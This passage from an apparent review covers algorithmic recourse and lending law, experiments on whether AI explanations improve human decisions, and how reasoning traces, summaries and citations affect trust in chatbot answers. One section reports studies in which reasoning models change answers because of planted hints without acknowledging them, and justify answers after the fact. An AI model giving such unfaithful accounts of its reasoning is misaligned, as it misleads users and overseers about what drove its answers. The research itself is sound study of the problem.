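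They also give the strongest argument against replacing reasons with recommendations. A method that looks for the easiest change tends to pass over anything a person can't change. If a decision depended largely on race, the applicant might hear only about income and debt, conclude that the outcome had been under their control, and never learn that they had grounds to challenge it.

### When the applicant complies and the lender refuses again

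An applicant who raises income to 52 and clears the debt scores exactly 30, the pass mark. If the lender has meanwhile raised the pass mark to 33, it will refuse the applicant again. The same happens if the lender retrains its model and the weight on income falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

The recommendations themselves can cause such changes. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) describes four people competing for two places. The pass mark turns out to be 0.51, and the two who miss it receive recommendations that would raise their scores to that level. Both reach it and reapply, but two newcomers also apply, and one of them scores higher. There are still only two places, so one person who reached the recommended score misses out again.

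König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, describe a slower version of the problem. A company's model has learned that good programmers tend to be active on the code-sharing site GitHub, so rejected applicants are advised to post more code. Many install tools that post automatically, and activity stops predicting skill. Once the company retrains the model, posting more code no longer helps applicants. A master's degree would probably keep its value, because studying makes people better programmers. König and colleagues therefore want systems to recommend only changes to the causes of the outcome that the model predicts. In their experiments, such recommendations stayed valid under a wide range of conditions, while ordinary counterfactuals often did not.

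Robust recourse adds a margin to the recommended change so that it can still work if the model changes. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) introduced ROAR, which considers every model within a set distance of the current one. It alternates between finding the nearby model that is worst for the current recommendation and adjusting the recommendation to suit that model with the least effort. In the loan example, the applicant would need a raise of 18 thousand instead of 12, bringing their income to 58 thousand instead of 52. That income would still be enough under either the higher pass mark or the lower weight, but not both together.

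Upadhyay and colleagues tested recommendations on a second model, trained on data that had changed. The table gives their results for logistic regression, with the lower-effort of two ordinary methods for comparison. Effort is the sum of the changes to all inputs, measured roughly in standard deviations.

| Data | What changed | Ordinary: effort | Ordinary: still worked | ROAR: effort | ROAR: still worked |
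|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | Errors corrected | 0.85 | 53% | 3.13 | 94% |
| Small-business loans | Time period | 1.50 | 16% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Portuguese pupils' grades | School | 5.29 | 43% | 10.88 | 67% |

Ordinary recommendations failed about half the time or more. Upadhyay and colleagues write that ROAR avoids this without substantially increasing the effort required, but here it took two to four times the effort of one ordinary method. ROAR compares better with the other ordinary method, which took slightly more effort on the small-business loans and worked only 31% of the time.

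The method of Karimi and colleagues also held up well on the German loans, at 93%, but it required the most effort of the non-robust methods, at 4.73. This seems to contradict their finding that it saves effort, probably because they count only what a person deliberately does, while Upadhyay and colleagues count every difference between the old profile and the new one, including changes that follow automatically.

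The recommended changes can be absurdly large. ROAR's were up to 30 times as large as those from the method proposed in *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024). With a neural network, the average change ROAR recommended could exceed the distance between the two most different people in the data.

*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods, using at most 50 people per test. Seven of the methods aim at robustness. When a neural network trained on the German loans was replaced by one trained on the corrected records, between 34% and 100% of their recommendations still worked, depending on the method. On another set of credit records, with 20 inputs, ROAR recommended changing all 20. CVAS recommended changing only one, and 70% of its recommendations had still worked in the German test. LARR, which scored 100% in the German test, found no working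 recommendation for a neural network that predicts reoffending. A lender would have to test these methods on its own model before relying on any of them.

Some of the extra effort comes from imperfect algorithms. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) gives a way to compute the best possible robust recommendation for logistic regression and similar models. Its score for a recommendation combines effort with a penalty for falling short of approval. ROAR's score was between 21% and 2,500% above the lowest possible, depending on the data and settings. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari, 2024) lowers the score further by using a forecast of the future model, such as whether the lender is about to tighten its policy. Even so, effort can rise steeply as the chance of success approaches 100%.

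All these methods burden the applicant so that the lender can stay free to change its model. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could instead promise, by contract, to approve anyone who makes the stated changes within a set period. The lender would then sometimes have to lend to people whom its new model considers too risky. That seems fair, since the lender decides when to retrain and can set the length of the promise. Such a contract wouldn't work where places are limited, because an employer with two vacancies can't promise them to ten people. For such cases, Ceccon and colleagues train a program to predict how the competition will respond and to set a target that should stay valid for a fixed time. In their simulations, it balanced difficulty against reliability better than existing methods.

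### What the law requires

American and European law both give refused applicants a right to reasons. Neither requires the lender to recommend anything.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to give specific reasons in an adverse action notice. Barocas and colleagues explain that the notice normally lists no more than four. They must be the actual reasons, and the lender may not leave out any principal factor. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". One method in the official guidance compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. In the loan example, this method would put credit history first. The recommendation to repay the debt and earn more could accompany the notice but could not replace it, because it omits the principal reason. Barocas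 and colleagues add that it is unclear whether lenders use the methods in the guidance.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that this created no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision, and that the GDPR did not directly address guidance on how to get a better result next time. The EU Court of Justice has since taken a broader view of the right to reasons. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be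 enough. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A counterfactual can then serve as an explanation without being a recommendation. For example, "With eight years of credit history, you would have passed" could satisfy the court even if the applicant could do nothing but wait.

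Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. This right, too, covers only reasons. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it should matter most when an employee makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply.

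Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would delay the rules defining and governing high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The amendments would not change the date for Article 86, but the article depends on the definition of high-risk systems, so borrowers might have little use for it until the delayed rules applied.

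### The best plan or the one people will follow

When a lender does recommend changes, the plan most likely to succeed may be so demanding that few applicants try it. An income target of 58 is safer than one of 52, but more applicants may give up on it.

Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020), in *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, asked people which kind of recommendation an app should show. In one version, a driver has a flight to catch. A long detour gives a 90% chance of arriving in time, but only 15% of users will take it. A more direct route gives a 15% chance, and 90% will take it. The researchers call the detour goal-directed advice and the direct route adoption-directed advice. Other participants were given versions about investment plans, training plans for a five-kilometre run, or plans for a healthier life. Some answered as the app's developer, some as its user, and some said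 which option was more ethical.

Of the 817 people in the analysis, 80.5% preferred the goal-directed option. The share was 90% for the flight and between 74% and 81% for the other three topics. The role people played made little difference. Many who chose the goal-directed option said an app should give its best recommendation and let users decide whether to follow it. Those who chose the other option often argued that it was better for many people to make some progress than for a few to succeed completely. Nobody gave this reason in the flight version, where arriving almost in time is worth nothing.

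The preference is less striking than it looks because both options in the experiment helped the same number of people. Of every 100 drivers, 15 would take the detour and 90% of them would catch the flight, which is 13.5 people. For the direct route, 90 would take it and 15% of them would catch the flight, which is also 13.5. Half the participants saw a narrower choice, between 60% and 45%, but the totals were again equal. Participants could therefore give each committed user the better chance without accepting fewer successes overall. They might have answered differently if the demanding plan had helped only half as many people.

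Dove and colleagues recruited 1,589 people and excluded nearly half, mostly for failing an attention check or misunderstanding how the two percentages were related. The rest were probably more careful than the average app user, and none of them had to follow the plan they chose. A refused borrower who has to find another 18 thousand a year may value the easier target more than they did, especially if the lender promises to honour it.

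## Law school test questions: do explanations improve joint decisions?

Unlike a refused borrower, someone who consults an AI system before making their own decision can overrule the system, and an explanation should help them see when to do it. Several teams have tested whether explanations do this, using questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use to select students. A typical question gives a short argument and asks which of several statements would weaken it. The question contains everything needed to answer it and has one right answer, so researchers can count how many of a model's mistakes people catch.

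### A model no better than its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier experiments that seemed to show explanations helping, the program alone did better than the person and program together. In one study, people judged 51% of hotel reviews correctly alone and 75% with the program's help, but the program alone managed 87%. Explanations could therefore have raised people's scores merely by making them follow the program's advice more often.

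Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the model was about as accurate as its users. People had to judge whether 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer 20 LSAT questions. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, unaided people scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The team recruited 1,626 crowd workers for the main experiment and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation.

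Most explanations for the reviews were highlights computed with LIME. No program could write a reasonable explanation of an LSAT answer at the time, so the team took explanations of the right answers from a preparation book and shortened them to at most two sentences. They wrote the arguments for the wrong answers themselves, in the same style.

With the model's help, people beat both the model and people working alone on every task. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. No kind of explanation significantly improved on showing only the answer and confidence. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the model's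 mistakes without help.

Bansal and colleagues also tried arguing for the model's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the model's low-confidence answers, but they did not become significantly more accurate, since a person who distrusts an answer still has to find the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result for 122 questions on which a model was unsure. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points and was not statistically significant.

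### A better result with a language model

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) also used LSAT questions, this time with ChatGPT-5, which could write its own explanations. They divided 80 university students into four equal groups and gave everyone ten hard questions, chosen so that the model was right on six and wrong on four. In the table, "recovered" means a student rejected the model's wrong answer and found the right one.

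| Shown with the model's answer | Agreed when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations raised both agreement and recovery, whereas explanations that only persuaded would have raised agreement and lowered recovery. The students who read the explanations were the only group to beat the model's 60%.

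The evidence for recovery is thin, however. Each rate is based on only 80 decisions, from twenty students facing four wrong answers, so 47.5% and 27.5% are 38 and 22 recoveries. The results might also have differed with another four questions. The paper prints the same test statistic, H(3) = 22.30, for accuracy and for recovery. Two different measures are unlikely to match to two decimal places, so one of the figures is probably a copying error. Comparisons between pairs of groups also support the accuracy result, but the paper reports none for recovery. No group answered the LSAT questions without the model, so it is unclear whether seeing its answer without an explanation helped or hurt.

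The same team found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people choose the panel that completes a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing a model's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

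A second experiment with puzzles had 100 participants in five groups, and the models were again right 60% of the time. People scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with help, and scores did not differ significantly between the kinds of help. Those who read a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. This was the lowest recovery rate of any group, although the differences in recovery narrowly missed significance.

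### The same rates with a more accurate model

The students' success on the LSAT depended partly on how often the model was wrong. Suppose the model had been right 95% of the time, and the students had still accepted 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. By the accuracy identity used earlier for reliance studies, they would have scored 0.95 × 89.2 + 0.05 × 47.5, or about 87%, compared with 95% if they had accepted every answer. Out of 100 questions, they would have corrected two or three of the model's mistakes and rejected about ten of its right answers. At these rates, people improve on the model only when it is right less than about 81% of the time.

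The rates would probably change, though. People who find that a model is nearly always right may agree with it more, and so reject fewer of its right answers. If they agreed with 99% of its right answers, they would need to recover from only about a fifth of the wrong ones to beat it. But they could also recover from a smaller share of the wrong answers, because a better model's remaining mistakes are likely to be on harder questions and people may stop looking for them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors miss a larger share of their targets when those targets are rare. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as an AI system becomes more accurate.

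### Used cars and several hundred other experiments

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how people can lose accuracy by overruling a fairly good model. 240 people judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable, with help from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised agreement with its right answers from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people still corrected only about 40% of its mistakes. Every group scored between 61.8% and 66.9%, so all of them would have done better by always following the model. When people overruled the model, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one about two-thirds of the time.

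Some participants also saw two verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs and one based on the car's specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the model's overall answer was equally likely to be right whether or not these two verdicts agreed. Participants still treated agreement as confirmation. When they could see that the verdicts agreed, they accepted 80.0% of right answers instead of 70.8% and corrected 25.0% of mistakes instead of 37.5%. Seeing the verdicts disagree did not change their decisions.

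*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people or AI working alone (g = −0.23).

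The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which the program was right 73% of the time on two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the program, still below the program alone. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the program. The person made the final decision in nearly all the experiments, and people who are good at a task are presumably also better at judging when the program is wrong.

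Explanations made no significant difference in this analysis, which compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them. The experiments may have differed in many other ways, so this is a weaker test than adding explanations within a single experiment.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53). They did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allowed that comparison. This time, the gains over people working alone were larger in experiments with explanations than in those without. This finding is exploratory, and persuasion alone could have produced it.

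Cohen and colleagues' LSAT result is unusual in this context. Researchers have suggested several reasons why an explanation might help people catch mistakes in one experiment but not in another.

### Whether people can check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. If a program says that Einstein was born in Ulm and shows a passage from a trusted encyclopedia confirming this, the reader needs no further check. If it calls a film review positive and highlights some praise, the reader still has to check whether the reviewer later condemns the film. They classified 29 published results and judged that the explanations allowed verification in five. Those five were also the only results in which they credited the explanations with making people and AI together perform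 better than either alone.

Several later experiments support them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass. Reasoning about such a profile cannot settle the answer. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most groups also saw an explanation, ranging from neutral to extremely persuasive. The explanations made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly change their accuracy. Inattention probably doesn't fully explain this, because the text appeared word by word and participants could answer only once it was complete.

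People do better when they see evidence they can weigh for themselves. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when people saw the evidence a model had found but not its verdict, they scored 79.3% on the claims the model got right, against 71.3% without this help, and did no worse on the claims it got wrong. No other form of help in the experiment achieved both. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of chatbot answers with a similar pattern, in which explanations increased reliance while sources helped people reject wrong answers.

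This account has more trouble explaining the LSAT results. Fok and Weld put Bansal's LSAT explanations among those that do not allow verification, yet ChatGPT-5's explanations apparently helped students find mistakes on the same kind of question. Fok and Weld could reply that verifiability depends on the explanation as well as the task, and that the newer explanations were easier to verify. That may be true, but if researchers decide which explanations are verifiable only after seeing the results, no result can count against the theory. The visual puzzles are also hard for the theory to explain, because the explanations did not help even though the grid contains everything needed to check a proposed rule.

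### The effort of checking

An explanation may be checkable but take too long to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They tested this in five maze studies with 731 people. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80%, picked one of four exits as the true one. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

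The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, grids of 50 by 50 squares, but not in small or medium ones, because following a path through a maze that large is far easier than solving it from scratch. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze, and they over-relied as much as they did with no explanation. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong answer. Raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

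Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations fail in many experiments because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task. One example they give is text comprehension questions like those used by Bansal and colleagues. Only 2% of the LSAT participants whose comments Bansal's team analysed said they had used the explanations to check the model's reasoning. The effort account also fits the visual puzzles better than verifiability alone does, since readers had to match sentences about shapes to a picture, much like matching written directions to a maze, whereas an LSAT explanation and its question are both in words.

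Payment may explain part of the difference between the two LSAT experiments. Cohen's students earned ten shekels, roughly three dollars, for each right answer, while Bansal's crowd workers earned 30 cents plus bonuses for a high score. But payment cannot explain the differences among Cohen's own groups, who were all paid on the same terms. Explaining those differences would require the model's explanations to be easier to check than the expert's, and the study did not measure how long people spent on the explanations or how hard they were to check.

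### The quality of the explanation

Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from Bansal's experiment and compared them with the model's. Students scored 55.5% with the expert explanations and 72.5% with the model's, which they also rated as clearer (4.40 out of 5, against 3.70). This is the most direct evidence that the wording of the explanation matters, because the questions and the model's accuracy stayed the same.

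Making explanations clearer or more polished probably won't be enough to improve joint decisions. In Bansal's experiment, highlights chosen by a person led to no higher accuracy than highlights computed with LIME, although more people said they were useful. Marusich's explanations became more persuasive without improving anyone's decisions.

Another possible reason ChatGPT-5's explanations helped is that the bad ones looked different from the good ones. For the LSAT explanations Bansal's team used, people who knew the right answers wrote the arguments for the wrong ones and gave them the same tone and length as the others, so readers had few clues to which was which. ChatGPT-5 had made the mistakes it was explaining, and its explanations may have contained a misread sentence or a step that did not follow. Researchers could test this by keeping the model's explanations for its right answers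 and substituting the expert's arguments for its wrong ones. If the visible difference is what helped, recovery should fall, even with the same questions and pay.

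## Chatbot answers that users cannot check themselves

A student who doubts an explanation of an LSAT answer can check it by rereading the question, which contains all the information needed. People also ask chatbots questions they could not settle themselves, and then the explanation may be their only basis for judging the answer. Palod and colleagues studied this situation with high school graduates and problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had learned mathematics, physics and chemistry at school, but generally not to the level the exam requires.

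Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and judged whether each was correct. Four were right and four were wrong. A correct judgement earned 25 cents on top of a flat $3. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw one kind of text:

- the reasoning trace that R1 wrote before answering
- a summary of that trace by a second model, GPT-4o-mini
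- an argument that the answer was right, written afterwards by a third model, DeepSeek V3
- arguments from DeepSeek V3 both for and against the answer

### False trust in the five groups

The paper's main measure is the false trust rate, the share of the answers people accept that are in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Someone who accepted answers by tossing a coin would score about 50% here, because half the answers were wrong. The measure ignores right answers that people reject, so the paper also gives accuracy, the share of all judgements that were correct. Since half the answers were right, the accuracy identity from the reliance studies gives the share of wrong answers that people rejected:

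wrong answers rejected = 2 × accuracy − right answers accepted

For the group that saw both sides, this gives 2 × 60.4 − 67.7, or 53.1%.

| Shown with the answer | False trust | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.3% | 53.8% | 60.9% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% | 60.4% | 76.0% | 44.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 56.2% | 64.6% | 47.8% |
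| Argument for | 43.9% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 41.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 40.9% | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53.1% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, and that only the two-sided format brings it below the level for bare answers. Their figures support neither conclusion, because false trust was highest for bare answers and every kind of added text lowered it. They attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge a bare answer. That may well be true, but any claim of an increase still has to use bare answers as the baseline.

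The results better support a narrower version of the conclusion. People who read a one-sided argument caught fewer mistakes, accepting about 58% of the wrong answers, against 53% for people who read nothing. Their false trust still fell because they also accepted many more of the right answers. The trace is harder to dismiss as mere persuasion, since it raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two. Only the two-sided format noticeably helped people reject wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of them, so the gain is six or seven judgements. The main text reports no significance tests.

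The tie on accuracy between the trace and the two-sided format also depends on half the answers being wrong. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and people had still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, readers of the trace would have judged 73% of answers correctly and readers of both sides 66%. False trust would have dropped to between 7% and 8% in both groups, although nobody had become better at spotting mistakes. False trust rates are therefore not comparable between studies with different shares of wrong answers.

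### Who benefits from hearing both sides

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem, might solve it given time, or could not solve it. The two-sided format did best when participants said they might solve the problem, with 64.0% accuracy and 35.7% false trust, against 61.7% and 41.3% for the trace. When they said they could not solve it, the trace did slightly better, with 58.9% accuracy and 43.9% false trust, against 56.7% and 45.9% for the two-sided format. The paper's recommendation of two-sided arguments is therefore weakest for the users the experiment was meant to represent.

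One of the paper's examples suggests a reason. R1 had solved an integral correctly, but DeepSeek V3 had to argue against the solution. It listed possible slips, such as getting a sign wrong near the end, but did not point to any actual error in R1's work. A reader who knows some calculus can see that this objection is empty, but a reader who knows none sees a fluent argument on each side and has little basis for choosing between them.

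The idea of arguing both sides is older than today's chatbots. Polleti, de Souza and Cozman (2020), in *Why should I not follow you?*, designed a recommender that gives reasons both for and against an item. It finds the reasons against by comparing the item with its alternatives, so a reason against the red phone might be that the green one's battery lasts longer. In a mock online shop, 31 students chose a phone after seeing one reason for each, then chose again after also seeing one reason against each. Fourteen of them (45%) changed their choice, and most agreed that the second version gave them more confidence in the recommendations. Since no phone was the right answer, the experiment can't show that the new choices were better. Everyone also saw the versions in the same order, so some may have switched only because they had a second chance.

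Palod and colleagues also asked whether the text helped people understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the traces. However, DeepSeek V3 wrote those arguments to defend answers R1 had already given, so they could not be a record of how R1 reached them. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of answers and judged correctly 66.7% of the time. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so finding a trace unhelpful was a useful warning about the answer.

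### What a reasoning trace can leave out

A trace is at least the model's own text, but it may be an incomplete account of what produced the answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the user's question and the trace so far. Something in the question can therefore affect the answer without appearing in the trace. Training that rewards only correct final answers does not directly reward the model for mentioning such influences.

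*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often this happens in 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first as written and then with a hint pointing to a wrong option chosen at random. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, then switches to D when told that a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes the answer is D. The professor's opinion has apparently changed the answer, so a faithful trace should mention it. If the trace gives only a chemical argument for D, the reader cannot tell how the model arrived at D.

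The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases where the hint was given in words. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of them. The rate was 35.5% for hints that the model itself had chosen that option in an earlier conversation, 53.9% for the professor's opinion, and 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. The rate varied even more between models, from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. It was 74.8% for R1, the model whose traces the high school graduates read.

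These percentages depend on the method. A second way of classifying the same traces gave 82.6% overall. In 2025, Chen and colleagues had found only 39% for R1, using less explicit hints. Some answers may also have switched by coincidence, in which case there was no influence for the trace to mention. But these caveats do not easily explain the gap between hints. That gap is a problem for users because expert opinions and earlier answers appear in ordinary conversations far more often than stolen answer keys.

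People who read only the final answer learn even less. A rougher keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young describes this as models suppressing what they had recognised, but the data don't establish that, since a short answer leaves out most of the trace anyway. In either case, the user misses the warning.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar signs without planting any hints. It tested models on pairs of yes-or-no questions that compared the same two things in opposite orders, so answering "no" to both would be a contradiction. Models sometimes answered "no" to both and changed their argument to fit. Inconsistent recall of the facts could produce the same pattern, but the paper gives several reasons to think the models were often justifying an answer they already leaned towards.

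An unfaithful reasoning trace may still contain a valid proof, and a reader who can follow it loses little. Someone who can't follow it would benefit more from knowing that the model had just adopted the professor's view.

### Why companies show summaries

OpenAI hid the traces of o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's reasons, which include user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces. The competitive worry is that a rival could train a smaller model on the traces, a technique known as distillation. OpenAI also did not want users to see traces that it had not trained to follow its policies.

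Readability is another reason to show users a summary. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Kambhampati says that R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem. He compares a summary to a teacher's explanation, which leaves out the teacher's false starts in solving the problem. Such an explanation is easier to follow, but the student doesn't learn how the teacher found the solution.

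Anthropic made the thought process of Claude 3.7 Sonnet visible but returned summaries for the Claude 4 models, which it said would prevent misuse. Its developer documentation now states that the text shown is never the raw reasoning trace. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral were still showing raw traces in March 2026, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026).

It is unclear how much users lose when they see a summary of a chatbot's reasoning instead of the full trace. In the experiment with entrance-exam problems, people who read summaries were slightly more accurate than those who saw only answers, but less accurate than those who read full traces. A summary may leave out confused reasoning that would have made a reader suspicious. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries in that experiment, with a limit of 250 words, and a company's own summaries may be better or worse.

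### Sources that people rarely open

Users who cannot follow a chatbot's reasoning can still check its answer against a source. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 people and a fictional assistant called Theta. Participants answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, and Theta was wrong on half of them. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

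| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources alone helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Rejection rates were low throughout because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound plausible. Sources alone gave the best overall result only because Theta was so unreliable. If people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates, adding an explanation to the sources would improve their accuracy with any assistant that is right more than about 57% of the time.

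Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones, so they accepted most wrong answers even when the explanation contradicted itself. The difference fits the suggestion that visible flaws helped students with the LSAT questions, but it rests on only three questions, which may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

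When sources were available, participants opened one in only 22% to 28% of cases, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. Participants rejected 37.0% of wrong answers when they opened a source, compared with 24.2% when they did not. The sources may not account for all of this difference, because more careful people may open more links. All the sources were real and relevant, and most of their information seemed accurate, so opening a source attached to a wrong answer could often reveal the error.

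Commercial systems also cite pages that do not support their answers. A user who opens such a page may become suspicious, but one who doesn't sees only a reassuring citation. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them chosen at random. Citations raised people's stated trust even when they were random. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations, though people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. The experiment did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers, but if most users open no cited pages, as with Theta, an irrelevant citation will usually go unnoticed.

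Users can still accept a wrong answer after opening a source. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One participant saw from a source that ChatGPT had given the wrong size for a Go board, and corrected the answer. But in four of the 30 instances where participants checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

### Evidence on the same page

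People may open evidence more often when it takes less effort. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. An AI system predicted whether each claim was true, and was wrong on half of them. Two evidence documents were one click away in the same window. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

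One group also read explanations of the verdict, a second read explanations of the system's uncertainty, and a third read neither. The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the predictions. Overall, people used 73.4% of the correct predictions and 35.7% of the wrong ones. But the explanations did reduce how much of the evidence people read. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Many people apparently treated an explanation as a summary they could read instead of all the evidence.

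The people in this experiment resisted wrong answers far better than Theta's users, but the two results are not directly comparable. Instead of using a prediction, participants could choose to "do more research", which is easier than committing to the opposite answer. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment does not show how well people would have done without it. Warren and colleagues also told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable and removed the publishers' names. Some people then judged credibility by whether a document contained statistics, which would be a poor guide outside the experiment.

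The system also displayed a certainty percentage. People used 62.6% of the high-certainty predictions and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty predictions were no more likely to be right. People evidently respond to stated confidence even when it is uninformative.

### How much a model's confidence can tell the user

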